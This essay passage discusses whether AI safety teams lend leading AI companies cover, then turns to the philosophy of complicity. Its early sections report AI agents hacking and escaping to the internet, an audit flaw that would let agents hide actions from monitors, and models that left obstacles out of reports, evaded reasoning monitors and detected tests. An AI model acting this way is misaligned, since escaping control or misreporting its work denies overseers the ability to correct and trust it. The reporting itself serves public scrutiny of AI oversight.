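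Anthropic's pause became public at the end of August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company had stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares Anthropic's pause with OpenAI's. Anthropic had previously said that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). By November the company was testing new unreleased models, so it had probably resumed the training.

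OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause was broader than the first and was supposed to cover all training of the most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

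However, OpenAI itself reported the repairs, based on its own tests. On 22 October two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

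### The model OpenAI scrapped

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of restraint than the pauses, because the company had a product ready to sell and its own tests prevented the release. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Holding the model back was probably expensive, because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for business customers and trying to raise money at the time.

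The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out less than two months later. According to its system card, OpenAI's report of its test results, it scored about the same as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

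OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because it reported poorly to users, but GPT-6.2, which it did release, was worse in this respect than GPT-6, which was already on sale. These comparisons are with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on the scrapped GPT-6.1. The episode shows that safety tests can stop a particular release, but it is weaker evidence that they make OpenAI wait until it has solved the problem.

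OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 came out, cites the internal pauses and the scrapped model as examples of how the company paces development. It also says that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release. Holding back GPT-6.1 was costly, so it is better evidence of caution than a promise. But it also helps reassure people about GPT-6.2, whose results were mixed.

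### Anthropic's longer delays

Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) says the delay was to better protect the model and other intellectual property from theft. A company would want that protection even if it didn't care about public safety. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that pauses could delay its revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

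On 30 November, shortly after the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about further measures. Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safeguards by then. This may be the delay mentioned in the filing. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in the company's systems. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

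A company that pauses releases can still use a new model itself, including to help build more AI. Earlier that month, METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic therefore also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

If each new model doubled the speed of research, which probably exaggerates the benefit of waiting, researchers would do half as much work during the wait as they would with the new model. A 14-day wait would then delay the next model by about a week, and a 90-day wait by about six and a half weeks.

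Staff at both companies were discussing stronger measures. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios report based on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions. They described unreleased models that were more capable than anything on sale but harder to control in internal tests. The options included keeping future models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued publicly on 22 November for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Neither company had committed to such a limit.

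The pauses show that these companies will give up some time and money for safety, but how much of this their safety teams achieved is harder to judge. A company with no safety team might also stop for two weeks if its software had broken into another company, because its lawyers and customers would insist. The teams deserve more credit in the case of GPT-6.1, because researchers raised the problem before release.

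### Promises withdrawn

Critics can point to earlier occasions when a company gained a reputation for safety from a commitment it later dropped. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research. Ellen lists this plan as an example of safetywashing, mocking it as "let’s build AI to superalign AI".

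The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke it up. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Former staff told reporters that the company had never come close to providing the promised fifth. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups so that safety would be part of all their work. There can be good reasons for this, but it makes promises about resources harder for outsiders to check.

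Anthropic's reversal was more explicit. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy without this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic said that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

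This reasoning may be correct, but Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in 2023, when it made the pledge. In the meantime, the pledge helped distinguish Anthropic from its rivals in the eyes of recruits and officials. The company still stopped some training within six months of dropping the promise, but it now decides when to pause and for how long, and nobody can accuse it of breaking its word if it doesn't.

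An older assurance is disputed in a similar way. Critics report that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said advanced that frontier. Some employees have said that staying behind the frontier was a priority at the time but never a commitment. If so, the assurance was weaker than Moskovitz thought.

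Anthropic has a better record on another early promise. In 2023 it said that if the evidence suggested AI was very hard to make safe, it would sound the alarm and might support halting progress. As late as July 2025 Amodei said he saw no evidence that AI would be uncontrollable. But in September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down, which is at least part of what the company had promised.

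### Lobbying

Companies that advertise their concern for safety have also lobbied against safety laws. In 2023 *Time* obtained documents in which OpenAI asked European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, arguing that the risk depends on how people use them. OpenAI's chief executive was publicly calling for regulation at about the same time.

Both companies took positions the next year on SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt safety plans and let the state sue them. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set such rules and that a state law could drive developers out of California. Anthropic said it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. Among other things, it wanted the state to penalise developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe rather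 than enforce safety standards beforehand, because, it said, nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. After legislators made several of the changes, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it.

A company can oppose a particular bill in good faith, since bills can be badly written. Anthropic's argument that the science was young also had merit. But penalties imposed after a disaster are weak protection against the kind Anthropic warns about, since a large enough disaster might leave no one to sue or collect damages. Critics also accuse Anthropic of trying to weaken New York's AI safety law and of letting its investor Amazon influence what it asked for in California.

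The charge that safety teams give companies cover depends less on whether the companies lobbied than on whether their safety work helped the lobbying succeed. Legislators may have taken Anthropic's advice because they trusted its researchers, or they might have made the same changes for any large employer in the state.

### What employees did

A commenter on Ellen's post predicted that employees would risk their jobs to speak out once the danger was real. Ellen had not heard of any researcher who had blown the whistle on an AI company. By late 2026 many more employees had taken a public position, though few had disclosed secrets.

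The largest action was *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026 with signatures from more than 1,100 employees. Company leaders soon adopted its language. OpenAI called its August post *Pacing model development*, and Amodei's September essay was titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Such a letter could influence executives because AI companies compete hard for skilled staff and cannot easily replace a thousand of them. But the July incident also gave executives a strong reason to slow down, so it is hard to separate the letter's effect from the incident's.

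People who resigned gave up that kind of influence but gained the freedom to speak. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew more attention than Mrinank Sharma's had in February, perhaps partly because Coxon was not a safety researcher. The same commenter claimed that people more easily dismiss warnings from someone whose job is to worry than from an ordinary engineer. The difference may also be because Sharma wrote in vaguer terms and before the summer's incidents.

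OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows how exposed insiders can be. Tomek Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR when METR investigated the July incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking the company's intellectual property. Jasmine Wang told remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns "could be next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

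OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the researchers about the importance of monitoring and was completing contracts with outside safety assessors (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no more specific reason.

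Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published the evidence. A company may have to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, even if they do valuable safety work. But whichever account is true, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to auditors, since staff don't know what the three did and so can't tell what to avoid. Korbak's warning also looks well founded. The following month OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some of the monitoring he had worried about.

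### Is there evidence that safety claims changed trust or laws?

There is little direct evidence that companies' safety work has made the public more trusting or laws weaker. A survey experiment could test the effect on public trust. Researchers would describe an AI company to two groups of people, mention its safety team to only one group, and ask both how strictly the government should regulate the company. They could also tell some people about a pause or a scrapped model, to see whether news of restraint reassures or alarms them.

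Ellen relies instead on a comparison with tobacco, drug and oil companies, which kept the public from noticing the harm their products did. The comparison only partly fits, because tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, whereas leaders of AI companies say openly that their products could be catastrophic. Anthropic's chief executive is also calling for the industry to slow down, which he would be unlikely to do if the company only wanted to seem safe, unless he thought that candour would itself reassure people.

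The July incident supports the commenter who thought safety staff could make a company look less safe. METR's investigation, which included Korbak's work inside OpenAI, revealed the scale of what had happened. Ellen could answer that this information came out after an accident that nobody could have hidden, because the victim was another company.

The risks don't seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic's listing in November was a record, even though its filing described security failures and devoted about 94 pages to risks. OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors may have found the safety work reassuring, or may simply have expected large profits.

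The evidence about laws is no clearer. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, which is also the critics' argument about safety teams. The White House accord is a better example for Ellen, because the government did not make the companies' safety promises binding. But President Trump already opposed restraining the industry, and might have asked even less of companies without safety teams.

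## Can someone reduce the harm of a project without sharing the blame for it?

Members of a safety team that prevents accidents, misleads nobody and speeds nothing up could still be complicit, because they may be helping an organisation do something it has no right to do. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, faced an extreme version of this problem after giving a medical talk in a war-torn country. A young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when he raped women, and she said yes. Her answer may have spared his victims an infection or an unwanted pregnancy, but Lepora and Goodin (2013) ask in *On Complicity and Compromise* whether it also made her complicit in the rapes.

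Lepora and her co-author, the philosopher Robert Goodin, think that a person who contributes to a wrong owes an explanation for it, even if she had good reasons. Someone who judges actions only by their effects will consider the question settled once it is clear that "yes" did less harm than any other answer. In practice, someone who thinks that good effects cancel everything else has no reason to look for a way of doing the same good while helping the wrongdoer less.

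### What counts as complicity?

Lepora and Goodin set three conditions for complicity. The person must voluntarily do something that contributes to someone else's wrongdoing. She must also know, or be at fault for not knowing, both that she is contributing and that what the other person is doing is wrong. She doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's aims. If she writes a cheque to a man who she knows will spend the money on weapons for a massacre, she is complicit even if she only wanted to pay a debt.

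People also use "complicity" for several other kinds of involvement. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their book, sorts these by whether the person carries out the wrong, contributes to it or does neither.

| Kind of involvement | What the person does | Is it complicity? |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | Shares in planning the wrong | No, it is worse |
| Collusion | Shares in a secret plan | No, it is worse |
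| Co-operation | Adopts a shared plan and carries out part of it | No, it is worse |
| Collaboration | Goes along with a plan that someone else made | Yes |
| Connivance | Tacitly lets the wrong happen | Only if this helps it happen |
| Condoning | Forgives the wrong | Only if this helps it happen or continue |
| Consorting | Keeps company with the wrongdoer | Only if this helps |
| Contiguity | Is physically close to the wrongdoer | Only if this helps |

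In the three worst cases, the person is one of the wrongdoers and is fully responsible for what they do together. In the last four, the person may have no effect on the wrongdoing, and their conduct may then be unsavoury but is not complicity. It becomes complicity if it contributes to wrongdoing, for example if criminals commit another crime because they know a witness won't report them.

This distinction connects the moral charge to the earlier arguments about trust. A safety team that has no effect on a company only works close to it. But if the team's existence helps the company recruit engineers or reassure officials, the team contributes to whatever the company does, even if none of its members wants that.

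### How they grade blame

Complicity comes in degrees. Lepora and Goodin make blame depend on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her own act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The online summary writes this as

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S),

where R is responsibility, B is badness, C is contribution and S is shared purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the form of the equation matters. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but she does not act freely, so R is zero and she bears no blame. Someone who contributes knowingly and freely is to blame even if S is zero.

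B refers to the act, not the person who commits it. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim does. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress.

The size of a contribution depends on several things, which Lepora and Goodin discuss separately:

- Centrality is the share of the likely ways of committing the wrong that need the contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang has a 70% chance of entering a vault with a stolen key and a 30% chance of using explosives. The man who supplies the explosives is necessary in 30% of cases.
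- Proximity is how few further choices and chances stand between the contribution and the wrong.
- Irreversibility is whether the contribution commits people to later steps that they can't easily undo.
- Planning role is whether the contributor helps make the plan or just follows it. A scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb and one who does a technical job for pay are both complicit, but in different ways.

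They judge all of these by what the person could have expected when she acted. A back-up assassin is complicit even if the first assassin kills the victim, because the first gun might have jammed.

### Why a complicit act can still be right

After working out how blameworthy an act of complicity is, Lepora and Goodin ask whether it was nevertheless the best choice available, and conclude that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". Their best-known example is Oskar Schindler, whose factories supplied the German war effort and who saved more than 1,200 Jewish workers from deportation and death. They also examine the aid organisations in the Rwandan refugee camps after the 1994 genocide, where helping the refugees meant working through the militias that had carried out the killings.

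They insist that such an act remains wrong in one respect even when it is right overall and done with good intentions. *Political compromise and dirty hands* similarly argues that politicians may be right to strike a deal and still wrong the people they represent.

Mellema (2016) takes a stricter view in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, arguing that it is always blameworthy to perform the kind of action that makes someone an accomplice. This seems too strict for Schindler, who used his factories to save people. Hugo Slim, who reviewed Lepora and Goodin's book for *Ethics & International Affairs*, notes that some readers may find their approach too focused on consequences and want to rule out certain regimes or industries altogether. He also thinks their low threshold for complicity is useful because it prompts people to justify themselves before they are too committed to change course.

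### Kutz on taking part

In *Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000) observes that the worst modern harms come from people acting together through institutions, and that one individual rarely makes a difference to them. He worries that if people were responsible only for the effects they produce, nobody would be responsible for these harms.

He answers that someone who intentionally takes part in a joint wrong is accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" she makes, because she acts with the aim of doing her part in something collective. When one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each purchase makes sense only as part of the picnic, so each friend can say "we had a picnic". The members of a group that does wrong can likewise say "we did it".

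*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) describes two of Kutz's examples. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them go into land mines. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She tells herself she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks both are accountable, because Miriam's daily work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

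If Kutz is right, an AI safety researcher cannot escape blame by showing that development would have gone just as fast without her. But he has to say which project she has joined. She may describe it as keeping dangerous AI under control, while a critic describes it as building dangerous AI. Pauer-Studer considers this a weakness in Kutz's account, because people under suspicion tend to choose a flattering description, and some can deceive themselves into believing it.

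Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz blurs the difference between taking part in a project and contributing to it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at her door contributes to the Scouts without joining them. The two views therefore disagree about some safety work. An independent researcher might publish a method knowing that a company will use it to release a dangerous model. She would not be taking part in the company's project, but she would meet Lepora and Goodin's conditions if the release is wrong. An employee whose work could not possibly affect anything is not complicit on their view, but may be on Kutz's.

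Pauer-Studer would instead test whether the institution makes it impossible to meet the standard that defines the person's job. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the special courts of the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. In 1943 he arrested the Gestapo chief at Auschwitz for 2,000 killings that had not been ordered from above, and he obtained an arrest warrant for Adolf Eichmann over stolen diamonds. He took real personal risks, but he could not prosecute Hitler or Himmler for ordering the extermination of the Jews, and his main trial suited Himmler, who wanted to deter camp commandants from corruption. Morgen did not share the aim of mass murder, so Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz's test fits him badly. She considers him complicit because he saw himself as serving justice in a system that had made justice impossible.

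AI companies do not exist to commit crimes, so only the form of this argument applies to them. A safety researcher can coherently say that her job is to make her company's systems safe if her findings can stop a release, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. She could not coherently say this if the company overrode every such finding.

### The doctor and the tortured prisoner

Lepora and Millum (2011), in *The Tortured Patient*, apply these ideas to a doctor whom the authorities call to treat a prisoner. Interrogators have beaten him so badly that he may die. Expert treatment would greatly improve his chances, but the doctor expects that they will torture him again once he recovers. Lepora and the bioethicist Joseph Millum assume that the torture is wrong and that the doctor agrees. They ask her to consider three things:

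- The consequences. Help for the prisoner counts in favour of treating him. A promotion for the doctor counts for nothing, though a threat to her life may excuse her. If a boycott by doctors would make torture harder, she should take that into account, but she often has no evidence that it would.
- The prisoner's wishes. Only he can decide whether he would rather survive and face more torture or avoid it at a greater risk of death.
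- Her degree of complicity. This depends on how much she helps the torturers and how far she shares their intentions.

If the doctor treats the prisoner because he asks her to, she helps the torturers but shares none of their aims, so her complicity is low. A second doctor might give the same treatment because it is her job. She may say that she never wanted anyone tortured, but to earn her pay she has to intend to help her superiors. Lepora and Millum can tell the doctors apart by asking what each would do if the prisoner refused treatment and the authorities still demanded it, since the first doctor would then refuse to treat him.

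A doctor who accepts some complicity should still keep it as small as she can. Suppose the torturers want her to certify the prisoner's fitness so that they can torture him without killing him. He has a heart condition and wants to stay alive. Lepora and Millum think she may report the condition but should leave out anything else that would help the torturers, such as his fears. She can also secretly collect evidence for a later trial.

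Many doctors reject this reasoning. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, points out that the Declaration of Tokyo treats any medical complicity in torture as unprofessional, and that a doctor's presence can add to the victim's suffering. Lepora and Millum would keep such prohibitions, partly because doctors can cite them when refusing to take part, but would not automatically expel every doctor who breaks them.

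In *Complicity and torture* (2017), the philosopher Henry Shue doubts that the case resembles real torture. He argues that modern psychological torture aims to make the victim compliant, so the doctor can't rely on what he says he wants. He adds that the authorities are unlikely to let one doctor get to know the victim, or to let her do anything that doesn't suit them. In *On complicity and compromise* (2016), a reply to their critics, Lepora and Goodin answer that a doctor who ignored the prisoner's request would abandon him, and might reinforce the torturers' message that he is helpless. This is a good answer to Shue's worry about consent, but if the regime controls everything the doctor does, she has little chance to reduce her complicity.

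### A biosafety officer and an AI safety researcher

The same factors apply to people who do safety work in other dangerous projects. The table compares the doctor with both a biosafety officer in a laboratory that makes viruses more transmissible and a safety researcher at a leading AI company. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Factor | Doctor | Biosafety officer | AI safety researcher |
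|---|---|---|---|
| Is the project wrong? | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Is she free to refuse? | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Does she know what she is contributing to? | Yes | Yes | In general terms |
| How central is her contribution? | Often very | Very, if the work needs her approval | Depends on the job |
| How close is it to the harm? | Very close | Close | Usually several decisions away |
| Does she help make the plans? | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
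| Does she share the project's purpose? | No | Usually | Often in part |
| Can she ask the people at risk? | Yes | A few of them | No |

The main difference between the cases is whether the project is wrong. If it isn't, B is zero and there is nothing to be complicit in, however much someone contributes. Everyone in the doctor's case agrees that torture is wrong. Lipsitch and Inglesby's risk estimate would make work on enhanced viruses hard to justify to outsiders who never agreed to it, while under Fouchier's estimate the danger would be negligible. A biosafety officer with good reason to believe Fouchier's estimate bears little blame.

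Safety work can also change whether a project is wrong. Treating a tortured prisoner doesn't make the torture any less wrong. But if a virus laboratory is wrong only because it exposes outsiders to too much risk, a biosafety officer who made it safe enough would remove what made it wrong. An AI safety researcher could in principle do the same. If she only reduces a very large risk to a large one, the project may still be wrong, and she has helped it proceed.

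The doctor may risk her life by refusing, since at least one Iraqi doctor was executed for refusing to take part in torture. The other two risk losing a salary and perhaps a career, which is a much weaker excuse for taking part. AI researchers are in demand and can usually find other work.

It is harder to judge what a contributor knows. A biosafety officer usually knows what each experiment involves, whereas an AI researcher may not know how the company will use her methods. Both may sincerely believe the project is justified, and if they are wrong, they are at fault for the mistake only if they should have known better. Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith cannot claim to be unaware of the danger, since they have publicly said how grave they think it is. Carlsmith argues that someone else may build the technology anyway. If that argument fails, he is knowingly contributing to a grave wrong,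 though he could still be right to take the job if he prevents enough harm.

The biosafety officer's contribution is central if the experiment cannot go ahead without her approval. Someone at an AI company is in a similar position if a model must pass her tests before release. A colleague who writes theoretical papers is further from any harm, because managers must choose to use her ideas and then to release the system. But her contribution may be less reversible, because a published method is hard to take back. A researcher who helps decide what counts as safe enough to release also helps make the company's plans.

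A biosafety officer often shares the laboratory's aim of preparing for pandemics. That adds to her blame only if the aim itself is wrongful. AI safety researchers vary more. Some would rather nobody built the technology, while others want to build it carefully or own shares in the company. To apply Lepora and Millum's test for the doctor, one can ask whether the researcher would do work the company wanted that made its model easier to sell but no safer. If she would, safety is not her only reason for being there.

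The people at risk can't give the biosafety officer or the AI researcher permission the way the prisoner can give it to the doctor. The Cambridge residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research came closest, but they spoke for only one city. A pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system could harm people everywhere, and nobody can ask all of them for permission.

### Many hands

Large projects also spread responsibility across so many people that each can blame somebody else. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Lepora and Goodin illustrate it with the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which hundreds of aircraft took part and, by their figure, 35,000 people died. A pilot might have thought that the result would have been the same if he had been ill that day.

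They give two reasons why he would still be responsible. In an ordinary raid, each pilot's bombs usually kill some people who would otherwise have survived. And even if the other pilots would have destroyed the city without him, he could have made the difference if enough of them had failed. Kutz doesn't need either reason, because he thinks the pilot is accountable for taking part.

The first reason only partly applies to an AI company. An AI catastrophe might be a single event that kills everyone or no one, so an employee could not point to a few deaths as her own share. But she could have slightly changed the probability of the catastrophe. If 2,000 people were equally responsible for a 10% chance of eight billion deaths, each person's share would be 400,000 expected deaths. These shares are invented, and real contributions are far from equal, but the example shows that a small part in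 a large enough risk is still serious.

*Excuses, excuses* (*AI and Society*, 2025) reviews studies that asked AI developers about their own responsibility. It finds that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role, which counts against the idea that they simply hide behind their job descriptions. It also finds that they lack a strong professional community where they can bring their choices for ethical scrutiny, and that their workplaces often make it hard to act on their views. But the evidence concerns developers in general, so it may not describe safety staff at leading companies, and people may sound more conscientious in a study than they are at work.

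The lack of a community matters because a worried employee who acts alone may change nothing. Signing the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* was one way for employees to act together. On Lepora and Goodin's view, signing could reduce their blame if it made a slowdown more likely. Kutz could answer that the signers were still taking part in the project they wanted to slow down.

### Are AI companies like tobacco companies?

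Some critics compare people who work at AI companies with people who work for tobacco companies. Commenters argued about this comparison under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post that urges people to say plainly what they believe about AI risk. One commenter, who helps make Anthropic's models more capable, wrote that working at an AI company requires less of a moral failure than working at a tobacco company, even though it can do much more harm.

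A critic called this special pleading. Tobacco kills about eight million people a year, while AI far more capable than people could kill about eight billion. In the critic's view, AI employees think better of themselves only because society has condemned tobacco for decades and has not yet condemned AI. They also can't claim they weren't warned, since the heads of their own companies have acknowledged the danger. The critic conceded that a few AI employees might be reducing the risk.

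The Anthropic employee replied that you can't judge people's character by multiplying deaths they don't expect to cause, and argued that people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century, for example, were not unusually evil. The employee conceded that many AI workers may be guilty of negligence or wilful ignorance, but thought that most people would fail in the same way. Another commenter answered that most people never seek so much power over others, and that those who do have a duty to use it well.

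The two sides were mostly arguing about different parts of Lepora and Goodin's formula. The critic stressed how bad the harm could be, and the employee stressed what AI workers know and believe. Both matter. Sincerely believing that the work is safe reduces blame, but less so if the person avoided the arguments against that belief. The employee had not avoided them, and estimated about a 25% chance that working at Anthropic was a horrible mistake. Someone who accepts those odds can't claim they didn't know the work might be wrong.

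The tobacco comparison fits safety researchers less well than it fits people who make AI more powerful. A safety researcher is more like a tobacco chemist trying to make a less deadly cigarette. If the new cigarette saved more smokers than it attracted, she might be right to develop it, though she would still be helping a company sell something that kills its customers. Tobacco's harm is also certain and well measured, whereas the worst harm from AI may never happen. But most of the people AI might kill have no choice about the risk, while adults who smoke have at least some.

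## Does it matter that someone else would do it anyway?

People who contribute to a dangerous project often say that someone else would do the same work if they refused. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this excuse in *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973) through the example of an imaginary chemist called George. George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and is struggling to find a job. His family is under strain because his wife has to work while their children are small. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he replies that the research will continue without George, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would probably push it harder.

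### George's integrity

Utilitarianism is the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would probably go more slowly. Williams questioned this answer, and especially the idea that it was obvious. He paired George's case with that of Jim, a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty innocent prisoners. Their captain offers to release the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was "probably right" that Jim should accept, but not obviously right.

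Utilitarians hold people responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as well as for what they do. Williams calls this negative responsibility (Florida International University, *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”*). On this view, if George knows that his refusal will lead to worse weapons, he is responsible for them even though another man makes them.

Williams thought this ignored each person's special responsibility for his own actions, which he connected with integrity, in the sense of wholeness. Venkatesh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, takes him to mean that a person has integrity when his actions follow from his own projects and convictions. George has built his life partly around his opposition to chemical weapons. A utilitarian has to treat that opposition as one preference among many, which George should set aside if a more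 zealous man would otherwise take the job.

Utilitarians have several replies. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argues that any plausible moral theory will sometimes ask people to set aside their deepest commitments, for example to save lives in an emergency. Venkatesh adds that a utilitarian should count the loss of a commitment as a real harm. If George's opposition would have led him to vote, march and argue against chemical weapons for decades, the job must do a great deal of good to make up for losing that. On this view George may be right to refuse, but only because refusing happens to do more good overall, and Williams objected to settling the question by that calculation.

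Other utilitarians point to side effects, such as George's misery or the bad example he would set. Williams answers them in a passage that the University of Notre Dame reproduces in *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*. If George would be miserable only because he thought he had done wrong, a utilitarian must regard the misery as irrational and give it little weight. Williams also doubts that George would influence anyone, because his choice is not public and other chemists have probably made up their minds.

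Someone who thinks George should take the job can still accept part of Williams's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes a ship's officer who beats drowning people away from an overcrowded lifeboat. He saves as many people as possible, but it would be wrong to tell him to think no more about it. George would likewise have reason to regret his work on weapons, even if he had kept out someone worse.

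### What if George made the work safer?

In Williams's story, George does good by being less zealous than his rival. The philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a similar scientist, who takes a weapons job and works as slowly as he can without losing it. Glover warns that this man would have to lie constantly and might find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life (*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"). If George's job were to make the laboratory safer, he could do it well and openly. Williams's objection would also be weaker, because George would be acting on his own wish to prevent harm, though he would still be working for a laboratory whose purpose he opposes.

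In a weapons laboratory, better containment protects the staff and the neighbours but does nothing for the people an army might use the weapons against. Safety work can do more in a virus laboratory or an AI company, where much of the danger comes from accidents.

If George turned down a safety post, the laboratory would probably give it to another safety officer, not to a zealot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a leak is 2% with no safety officer, 1% with the next-best candidate and 0.8% with George. By taking the job, George cuts the risk from 1% to 0.8%, though he may feel that he has cut it from 2%. Any harm he does should also be compared with what the other candidate would have done. If the laboratory uses its safety officer to reassure the neighbours, the other candidate would probably have reassured them just as well.

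### When does the excuse hold?

Glover distinguishes between saying that an action makes very little difference and saying that it makes none.

Glover thinks "very little difference" is usually a bad excuse. Sometimes the size of a problem misleads people, since a donation that saves one life is valuable even if millions stay hungry. In other cases each contribution really is tiny. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Each bandit decides that he has harmed nobody because no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers are just as hungry as before.

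Glover's principle of divisibility holds that when many small contributions add up to a noticeable harm, each contributor is responsible for a share of it. In his example, each bandit has still taken 100 beans, one person's lunch. Similarly, if hundreds of engineers each bring a dangerous AI system forward by an hour, each has done a small amount of harm rather than none.

This principle is no answer to someone who says his action makes no difference at all. If one bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the villagers lose the same number of beans. Glover gives the examples of a scientist who says someone else will do the weapons research if he doesn't, and of people who defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover points out that a hired killer could make the same argument, and few people would accept it.

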